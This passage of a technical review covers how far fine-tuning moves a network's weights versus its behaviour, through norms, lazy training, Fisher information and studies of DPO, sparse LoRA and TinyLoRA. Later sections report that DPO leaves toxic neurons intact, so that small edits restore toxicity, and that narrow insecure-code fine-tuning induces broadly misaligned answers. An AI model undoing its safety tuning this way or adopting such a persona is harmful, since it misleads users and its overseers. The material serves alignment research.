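A real training step averages over a batch of examples, and the average need not have rank one. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the stable rank, $\|\Delta W\|_F^2 / \|\Delta W\|_{\text{spec}}^2$, which indicates how many directions a matrix spreads its effect over. It is 1 for the aligned update above and about 1,000 for the random one. In image classifiers with layers of 300 neurons, the stable rank of a gradient step stayed below 10 even for large batches, for which it could have been as high as 300, and the steps remained well aligned with the layer's inputs. The argument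 also applies to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the gradient weight by weight, because in wide layers this rescaling preserves the low-rank structure up to constant factors. These measurements are of single steps, and the sum of thousands of steps can spread over more directions.

A weight matrix that starts out random has a high stable rank. If it is square, with width $n$ and a spectral norm of 1, its Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{n}$. A rank-one update with the same spectral norm has a Frobenius norm of only 1. The update can therefore contribute as much to the layer's output as the original weights do, while the relative Frobenius change is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 3% at a width of 1,024 and 0.8% at a width of 16,384. Someone who compares relative weight changes between a small and a large model can wrongly conclude that training changed the large one less, when it changed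 the outputs of both equally.

Yang and colleagues showed this effect by training networks with widths from 16 to 4,096 to distinguish airplanes from cars in 200 small images. They set the learning rates so that the spectral norm of each update scaled with that of the weights. As the networks got wider, the relative change in the hidden activations stayed roughly constant. The relative change in the weights also stayed roughly constant when measured by the spectral norm, but it shrank when measured by the Frobenius norm. They concluded that the common claim that weights hardly move in very wide networks depends on which norm is used.

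The spectral norm of an update is only an upper limit on how much the layer's output changes for an input of a given size. The change reaches that limit when the input lies in the direction the update stretches most. An update that acts only on input directions that never occur can have a large spectral norm and no practical effect. The spectral norm also takes more computation than the Frobenius norm, because it requires the matrix's largest singular value rather than a sum of squares.

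### How changes compound across layers

In a deep network, a layer receives inputs that updates to earlier layers have already changed. If layer $l$ computes $h_l = W_l h_{l-1}$, the change in its output is

$$\Delta h_l = \Delta W_l\, h_{l-1} + W_l\, \Delta h_{l-1} + \Delta W_l\, \Delta h_{l-1} .$$

The three terms are the effect of the layer's own update, the change it passes on from the layer before, and the interaction of the two. Because of the interaction, relative changes multiply across layers. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* turns this into a theorem for a plain stack of $L$ layers. Let $r_k$ be the relative Frobenius change in layer $k$, and let $\tilde f$ be the network after the update. Then

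$$\|\tilde f(x) - f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; C^L\,\big[(1 + r_1)(1 + r_2)\cdots(1 + r_L) - 1\big]\;\|f(x)\|_2, \qquad C = \frac{\beta\,\kappa^2}{\alpha}.$$

The constants come from the theorem's two assumptions. First, the activation function must preserve the length of every vector, and the distance between every two vectors, to within the factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Second, every update, and every weight matrix before and after its update, must have a condition number of at most $\kappa$. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of the most it stretches any vector to the least.

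The factor in front of the bracket makes the bound very loose. Even if $\beta/\alpha = 1$, a condition number of 10 makes the factor $10^{32}$ in a 16-layer network. For their learning algorithm, Bernstein and his co-authors drop the factor and use the bracket alone to model how fast the gradient changes. In that model, changing every layer by 1% changes the gradient of a 16-layer network by at most 17%. Changing every layer by 10% changes it by up to 359%, compared with up to 21% for a two-layer network.

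Their experiments support this dependence on depth. They trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, froze them at ten points during training, and moved each layer's weights along their gradient by a chosen fraction of the weights' size. The loss and the gradient grew almost exponentially with that fraction in the 16-layer network, and much more slowly in the 2-layer network.

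However, both assumptions are doubtful for real networks. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so no positive $\alpha$ works for it, and the paper instead models the loss of half the inputs by setting $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$. The condition on the updates is a bigger problem. A rank-one update sends most directions to zero, so its condition number is infinite and the theorem gives no information about it. The same is true of any LoRA update to a large matrix. The paper suggests that a little noise often makes updates full-rank, but an update that is full-rank only because of noise still has a huge condition number.

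Yang and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, later called this assumption a flaw. For a single layer with the 4,096-wide matrix, the bracket equals the relative Frobenius change of 6.4%, but the aligned update changes the output by about 410%. They argue that the relative Frobenius change has to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a square matrix of width $n$ to keep the change in the layer's output in proportion.

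### Networks so wide that the weights hardly move

If we make a network wider and wider, training can change its function by a fixed amount while the relative weight change goes to zero. Consider

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

with weights and inputs of size 1. To raise the output by 1, it is enough to move each weight by $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the direction of its input. With 10,000 weights, that is a relative weight change of 1%, and with a million weights it is 0.1%. The number of contributions grows faster than each of them shrinks.

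Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found the same in deep networks. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and repeated this at many widths $n$. The relative Frobenius change fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the input and output layers and as $1/n$ in the layers between. They also proved that, if the learning rate is small enough, the outputs of an infinitely wide network stay equal to those of its linearisation,

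$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, \theta) = f(x, \theta_0) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

throughout training. This works because the Jacobian hardly changes when no weight moves far.

A constant Jacobian makes it possible to predict how training on one input affects another. For a network with one output, the tangent kernel is

$$K(x, x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top .$$

If the output on $x'$ is too high by $e$, a small gradient descent step on the squared error lowers the output on $x$ by an amount proportional to $K(x, x')\,e$. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) measured how much the kernel $K$ changes during training. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in a network with 500 neurons per layer but stayed almost fixed in one with 10,000.

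Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that a model's output scale, and not only great width, can make it behave like its linearisation throughout training, which they call lazy training. Suppose we multiply a model's output by $\alpha$ and start it at zero. To reach a given target, the output before scaling then has to change only $1/\alpha$ as much, and they prove that the distance the weights move also shrinks as $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, a thousandth of the movement produces the same change in the scaled output. The same weight distance can therefore correspond to very different changes in output in models that differ only in this constant.

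Researchers disagree about how many useful networks train in the lazy regime. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that a wide image classifier agreed closely with its linearisation on the full CIFAR-10 data set, and suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in this regime. When Chizat and colleagues forced standard classifiers into it on the same data, the accuracy of a widened VGG-11 network fell from 89.7% to 61.7%, and that of a widened ResNet from 91.0% to 56.7%. An older linear method with random features reached 84.2%. Part of the gap came from numerical difficulties, since another group had reached 77.4% with an architecture designed to avoid them. But the gap is large enough to show that good image classifiers usually train outside the lazy regime. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that infinite width need not cause lazy training, because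 under other scalings the internal activations keep changing however wide the network is, and such networks can do better.

Linearisation is more plausible for fine-tuning, which starts from weights that are already good. But in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note that earlier experiments found linear behaviour in only some fine-tuning runs. They induce it by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2$ to the loss. For a squared loss, they prove that the weights then stay within a distance proportional to $1/\lambda$ of the original weights $\theta_0$, however long training lasts, and they bound the gap between the model and its linearisation. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model learns the new task less well.

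### Small updates with wide side effects

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that a penalty on the size of an update need not protect everything else the model does. The linear model $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ illustrates their argument. Suppose we want to raise the output on the input (1, 1) by 2. The shortest update that does so, which gradient descent finds, adds 1 to each weight and has a length of 1.41. It also raises the output on the input (1, 0) by 1. Adding 2 to $\theta_2$ alone would have left that output unchanged, but that update has a length of 2, so choosing the shortest update caused the side effect.

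For nonlinear models, the proof uses the space of directions spanned by the Jacobians at the fine-tuning examples. Gradient descent in the lazy regime moves the weights almost entirely within this space. Suppose that every step of length 1 within it changes the outputs on some other set of inputs by a root mean square of at least $\gamma$. If the errors on the fine-tuning examples have a total size of $r$, and a step of length 1 can correct at most $\sigma$ of it, then the update must have a length of at least about $r/\sigma$. The outputs on the other inputs must therefore change by at least $\gamma r/\sigma$, up to a constant factor. The proof relies on the weights moving only a small distance, which ensures that the linear approximation holds.

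In experiments with a small attention model, a penalty on weight distance substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but the outputs on the test inputs still changed a lot when the fine-tuning and test inputs overlapped strongly. The outputs changed more when the test inputs were more spread out, and so further from the fine-tuning examples. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that this might explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a language model's behavior on unrelated questions, but they tested only small models on artificial data. Their lower bound also gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because $\gamma$ describes the least sensitive direction in an ever larger space.

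### Measuring a step by its effect on the outputs

If some directions in weight space matter more than others, we can weight them accordingly. For a model that outputs probabilities, the right weights follow from the KL divergence. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of token $y$ on some fixed input, and let $\Delta$ be a small update. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

$$\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx -\Delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y)\right]\Delta ,$$

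where $y$ follows the model's own distribution $p_\theta$. There is no constant term, because the KL divergence of a distribution from itself is zero. The linear term vanishes too, since

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

As *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) puts it, the second-order term therefore dominates for small steps. Differentiating the sum of the probabilities once more shows that $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)^\top]$. Averaging over inputs $x$, we get

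$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\right].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each measures how sensitive the outputs are to a step in that direction. A step of length 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 produces a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of the same length along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 produces a KL divergence of 0.00005, so the functional distance is 10,000 times smaller.

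This also explains why random steps are usually harmless. A random step spreads over all directions, so its effect depends on the average eigenvalue. Suppose a network has a million weights, and 100 of its directions have eigenvalue 100 while the rest have 0.01. The average is 0.02, so a random step of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0001. A step of the same length along one of the 100 most sensitive directions produces about 5,000 times as much.

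Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, found that the effect of a step in the weights of an image classifier depends strongly on its direction. They used the matrix $J^\top J$, averaged over inputs, which plays the role of $F$ when we measure squared differences in the outputs. In a VGG-11 network with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fewer than one eigenvalue in 10,000 exceeded 0.001. Random steps of length 1 left the accuracy between 88% and 91%. A step no longer than that along sensitive eigenvectors reduced it to 13%, and the network classified most images as cars. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, random steps reduced the accuracy from 98% to about 97%, and a chosen step reduced it to 70%.

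Fisher distance also ignores small steps along the continuous symmetries, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron, which L2 distance counts as real changes.

### Natural gradient and elastic weight consolidation

Ordinary gradient descent chooses the step that lowers the loss most for a given L2 distance. The natural gradient replaces L2 distance with KL divergence. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) proves that the natural gradient points in the direction that changes the objective most for a given small divergence between the old and new distributions. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) gives this direction as $F^{-1}\nabla L$, and a descent step moves in the opposite direction.

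Suppose the loss has the gradient (1, 1), and $F$ has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 along the two axes. If we allow a KL divergence of 0.005, ordinary gradient descent moves each weight by 0.01 and lowers the loss by about 0.02. The natural gradient moves the sensitive weight by 0.0001 and the insensitive one by 1, which lowers the loss by about 1, as long as the approximations hold over that distance. It moves the weights 71 times as far for the same change in the outputs, so it would look like the more drastic update if we compared only weight distance.

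Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the same matrix to protect old abilities while a network learns a new task. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives its loss as

$$\ell_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2 ,$$

where $F_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on the old data and $\lambda$ here sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 if its entry is 100 and 0.00005 if its entry is 0.01, so training mostly changes the weights to which the old task is insensitive.

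The penalty also has a probabilistic interpretation. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the method treats what the network learned from the old data as a bell-shaped distribution over weights, centred on the old solution, with the Fisher matrix determining its width in each direction. This derivation requires the full matrix, which would have $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights, so people often keep only the diagonal.

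### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The diagonal does not distinguish aligned changes from cancelling ones. For one output of the 4,096-wide matrix, the exact matrix $J^\top J$ gives a squared change on the chosen input of 16.8 for the aligned update and 0.0041 for the random one. All its diagonal entries are 1, so the diagonal version gives 4,096 × 0.001² = 0.0041 for both, which is correct for the random update but 4,096 times too small for the aligned one. Averaging over many different inputs reduces this error, and the error disappears for completely unstructured inputs, but training produces aligned updates on structured inputs. This may be one reason Fisher-weighted distances have a weak record of predicting what a language model forgets.

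Even the full matrix is unreliable for large steps. Moving the two-weight network $a \cdot b \cdot x$ from $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ leaves its output unchanged. For $x = 1$, the linear approximation adds 9 for the change in $a$ and subtracts 0.9 for the change in $b$, so it predicts that the output rises by 8.1. It is wrong because it omits the product of the two changes, which is $-8.1$.

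Probabilities close to 0 or 1 cause another kind of error. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.999, and a single weight equals the difference between their scores. The Fisher information for this weight is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. For a step of 10 in either direction, the quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.05. If the step makes the likely token even more likely, the true value is 0.009. If it favours the other token, the likely token's probability falls to 0.04 and the true value is 3.1, more than 60 times the prediction. A weight can therefore have a low Fisher value just because the model is currently confident.

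Dhawan and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation on networks that learn several tasks in sequence. In several examples, even the exact second-order formula did poorly at preserving accuracy on earlier tasks, so better estimates of $F$ would not have solved the problem. Their method makes a linear approximation only at each activation function and keeps the products of weights from different layers. It would be exact for the two-weight network, and it clearly outperformed elastic weight consolidation in their experiments.

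The Fisher matrix also depends on the inputs and outputs over which we average. An update can have almost no Fisher length on encyclopedia articles and a large one on computer code, because the model's outputs are sensitive to different weights on different inputs. The definition averages over tokens the model would produce, but many programs use the correct tokens from the training data instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* shows that the two matrices coincide when the model's distribution matches the data's. There is no reason to expect this on data the model has not yet learned.

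Finally, some directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The quadratic formula predicts no change along them for a step of any length, so any change in the output comes from the higher-order terms it omits. At $(a, b) = (0, 0)$, both derivatives of $a \cdot b \cdot x$ are zero, so the Fisher matrix is zero in every direction. Changing $a$ alone has no effect at any distance. Changing both weights by 0.1 changes the output on $x = 1$ by 0.01, and doubling that step multiplies the squared output change by 16, instead of the 4 that the quadratic formula gives when the eigenvalue is nonzero. LoRA training normally begins at a similar point, with $B = 0$. Changing $A$ alone has no effect on the output at first, but the same change does once $B$ has moved.

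The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which deals with models of this kind. It uses the rate at which the volume of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens, rather than curvature. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, and we allow a squared output change of at most 0.0001 from zero. If the squared change were an ordinary quadratic bowl, $a^2 + b^2$, only 0.008% of the unit square would fall within this tolerance. For the product network, where the squared change on $x = 1$ is $a^2b^2$, the figure is 5.6%, including points as far from the origin as (1, 0), at a distance of 1.

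## Fine-tuning that changes behaviour while barely moving the weights

Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights, produce less toxic text. Its weights hardly moved, so they examined its activations to find out how the behaviour had changed.

### The neurons that promote toxic text

In each layer of GPT-2 medium, a feedforward block of 4,096 neurons reads the residual stream, a vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers, and adds the following to it:

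$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$. The neuron multiplies the value vector $v_i$ by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Both vectors consist of weights. The function $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained it on 90% of 561,808 labelled online comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so they selected the 128 value vectors closest to it in direction. These vectors make many insults and swearwords more likely.

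An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. The original model scored 0.453. Subtracting a scaled copy of a single toxic value vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, which confirms that the vector affects what the model writes.

To make the pairs of continuations that DPO needs, they prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own. For the rejected one, they used the probe to steer GPT-2's activations towards toxicity while it generated text. They made 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. The toxicity score fell to 0.208. The model became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 23.3. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with a swearword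 and the fine-tuned one with "work".

### How far the weights moved

Every parameter vector in the new model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original. The average norm difference was below 0.00001, except in the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores, where it was below 0.001. The toxic key and value vectors had also hardly changed.

The cosine figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 8 degrees apart, and the difference between them is at least $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2}$, or 14%, of the original's length. In the 4,096-wide matrix of the previous section, a 6.4% update changed the outputs to four times their typical size. The norm figure is much stronger evidence if "norm difference" means the length of the difference vector. If it means the difference between the two vectors' lengths, a rotation would not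 affect it.

### How small changes shift the residual stream

One of the most toxic neurons is number 770 in layer 19. DPO barely changes its key vector $k$ and its value vector, but the neuron fires less afterwards because the residual stream $x$ that reaches it has shifted. If the shift is $\delta$, the neuron's input changes from $k \cdot x$ to $k \cdot x + k \cdot \delta$, and $k \cdot \delta$ is negative on the prompts that used to provoke toxic text.

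The shift comes largely from value vectors in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$. But most neurons are inactive on any given token, and with GELU, inactive neurons have slightly negative activations. Multiplying the movements by these negative activations reverses them, so they push the residual stream along $\delta$.

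Suppose 10,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 opposite to $\delta$. Each neuron then adds 0.0001 along $\delta$, for a total of 1. If this lowers a toxic neuron's input from 0.8 to −0.2, its activation falls from 0.63 to −0.08. Together, the 10,000 value vectors have moved an L2 distance of only $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$. A single value vector with the same activation would have to move by 10 to produce the same shift.

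Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small and widely spread because DPO discourages the model from drifting from the original. But DPO's loss does not penalise weight distance. The short training run may also be part of the reason.

### Bypassing and removal

If the toxic neurons are intact, it should be easy to make them fire again. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as the original model's, and perplexity did not get worse. They concluded that DPO had left the toxic neurons in place and taught the model to bypass them. Multiplying a vector by ten moves it by nine times its own length, so the change that roughly restored the toxicity score left these seven vectors much further from their original values than DPO had.

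The experiment shows that the toxic neurons still work, but not that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by avoiding them. Making these neurons ten times as sensitive would probably raise toxicity no matter how training had lowered it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same preference pairs and a different toxicity classifier. They then ran each original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If reducing the toxic neurons' activations explains DPO's effect, patching only those neurons should reproduce most of it.

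| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Original, four groups of neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small changes in activation across all the feedforward neurons. A neuron adds less toxicity if its value vector points towards the toxic direction and its activation falls, or if its value vector points away from that direction and its activation rises. Either can happen whether the neuron's activation is positive or negative, which gives the four groups in the table. Between 52% and 58% of neurons changed in a way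 that reduced toxicity and the others in a way that increased it, so the fall in toxicity is the net result of many opposing changes.

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more, partly because the groups contain only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity. Patching with averages also removes the neurons' normal variation from token to token, which could have its own effects. As a check, the researchers patched the neurons whose changes increased toxicity, and toxicity scores rose, as their account predicts.

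They also lowered toxicity without any training. They multiplied the activations of 55% of the feedforward neurons by 0.99 or 1.01, whichever would reduce toxicity. Toxicity scores fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, no higher than after DPO, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text slightly less well. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 0.99 has the same effect as shrinking its value vector by 1%, so one could make this edit in the weights instead, with a relative change of at most 1%.

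The follow-up confirms that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place, but gives a different account of how DPO bypasses them. If the reduction in toxicity depends on small shifts throughout the network, then, as Yang and colleagues point out, it could be undone by small disturbances in many places, not only by changes to the toxic neurons. They found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between all value vectors before training and the same vectors afterward, which by itself still allows a relative change of about 14%. The evidence that the weights barely moved is therefore weaker for the three larger models than for GPT-2.

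*MetaSteer*, a 2026 paper on steering models, treats DPO as approximately adding one fixed vector to a model's internal state. According to the paper, this argument is exact only at the token where the preferred and rejected continuations first differ, and other token pairs may require vectors in other directions.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026) proposes a reason why DPO updates some weights much more than others. The gradient for a preference pair subtracts the effect of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, so weights that influence both in the same way receive little or no update. Also, only some of the pairs determine the direction of the update. The theory assumes that the network behaves like its linearisation, but experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights confirmed both effects. Uneven weight updates can still shift the activations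 of every neuron, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all later layers.

### Ten thousand numbers, well or badly placed

An update can also be small in the sense that training adjusts few parameters. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, asked whether the choice of parameters matters. In the LoRA update $BA$, they froze $A$ at random values, started $B$ at zero as usual, and trained only a limited number of $B$'s entries.

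To choose the entries, they ran the model on about 50 examples before training and averaged each entry's gradient across them. An entry has a large average if its gradients are large and mostly have the same sign. They trained the entries with the largest averages and, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

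| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K, 10,000 entries | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| RL, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500, 50,000 entries | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| RL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500, 50,000 entries | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of seven tests, 50,000 entries | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |

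On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training 10,000 chosen entries of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points, while training 10,000 random entries raised it by 0.3. However, the paper's appendix gives the untrained model's accuracy as 44.5% instead of 9.5%. If the higher figure is right, training the chosen entries added 20 points and training the random ones made the model much worse. The scoring program looks for the answer after a particular marker, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. The 7B model gives a cleaner comparison. It started at 53.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, and gained 21 points with chosen entries but less than 2 with random ones.

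Sehanobish and Lovering explain the difference by how well gradients agree from one training step to the next. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the total movement of entry $i$ has the size

$$|\Delta w_i| = \eta\,\Big|\sum_t g_{t,i}\Big| ,$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is its gradient at step $t$. Like the contributions of different weights to an output, these gradients add up only if their signs agree. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the gradients at different steps of supervised fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, and 93% of the gradient survived when the steps were added together. Under RL the cosine similarity was 0.08, and 34% survived. In supervised fine-tuning, almost any set of entries therefore receives a consistent signal, which would explain why random entries did nearly as well as chosen ones. Under RL, only a few entries do.

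This explanation is incomplete. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, 78% of the gradient survived under RL, yet training random entries raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 79.6%. Gradient size also matters. The 0.05% of entries with the largest gradients account for 8% to 15% of the gradient's squared length, whereas a random 0.05% would account for 0.05% on average.

Sehanobish and Lovering also plotted how much each model's predictions changed against the length of its update. They measured the change as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions over the 25 most likely next tokens, on the text of 100 maths problems. Because $A$ is random and frozen, the length of $B$ is almost proportional to the length of the full update $BA$, so the plot comes close to comparing weight distance directly with functional distance. At similar update lengths, the models with random entries predicted nearly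 the same tokens as the original, while those with chosen entries diverged from it. At the end of training, the KL divergence for Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 0.004 with random entries and 0.32 with chosen ones, a ratio of about 80. For the 7B model, the ratio was about 18.

Most of the chosen entries were in the first five layers of the Qwen models, but the predictions changed most in the late layers. As in GPT-2, small changes early in the network had their largest effect further on.

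Training only a few entries of $B$ can still change many weights, because each entry affects all of the more than one thousand weights in a row of the full matrix. The length of the update also does not shrink in proportion to the number of trained entries, because Sehanobish and Lovering multiplied the adapter's output by 32 in the runs that trained only some entries, compared with 1 or 4 in the runs that trained the whole adapter.

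### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix according to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top .$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the few directions in which the original matrix stretches its inputs most, and the $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. If the whole model has 13 of these numbers, they take up 26 bytes.

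RL that trained only 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs far less information because it only has to fit which answers were correct, while supervised training has to fit every token of the example solutions, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right.

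As with the smallest Qwen model, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. One comparison in the same paper uses a baseline from earlier work, in which the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Against that baseline, training 13 numbers adds less than 4 points. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Average accuracy across six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training adjusted 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it adjusted all 7.6 billion weights.

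The 13 numbers change almost every weight in the matrices they act on. Thirteen is the number of directions in weight space that training could use, not the distance the model moved along them.

Training thirteen numbers in random combinations was enough with TinyLoRA, whereas training tens of thousands of random entries achieved nothing in the Qwen base models. The two approaches differ in that TinyLoRA acts along the directions each matrix already amplifies most, and Morris and colleagues started mostly from instruction-tuned models, which already answer questions in a usable form. Sehanobish and Lovering likewise found that random entries worked almost as well as chosen ones for one instruction-tuned Llama model on MATH-500, though not on GSM8K. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for similar results, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems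 during its original training.

### Rank-one adapters and broad misalignment

Small adapters can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject they were trained on. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause this. Such an adapter changes one weight matrix by the product of one column and one row. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites the result as evidence that the effect is robust.

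Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the size of the update while holding the data fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with adapters in all its layers, and asked it eight questions unrelated to code. With rank-one adapters, 10.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. The share fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which could change every weight freely, produced about 0.3%, although it moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapters did.

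Drake and Eberstadt argue that the model already contains a direction in its activations that corresponds to a misaligned persona. A rank-one update has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so training uses this direction as a shortcut. With more capacity, training can teach the model to write insecure code without it. Consistent with this, the rank-32 updates were concentrated on the persona direction at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on weight distance and concluded that the difference comes from the update's rank structure, not its length.

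The pattern does not hold generally. The comparison between ranks comes from one training run per rank, and the peak at rank one was absent in the 7B and 14B versions of the model. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-one adapters, so rank may not be the only cause. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment from one adapter or many is sensitive to superficial features of the data. In its experiments, response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

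### Were the abilities already there?

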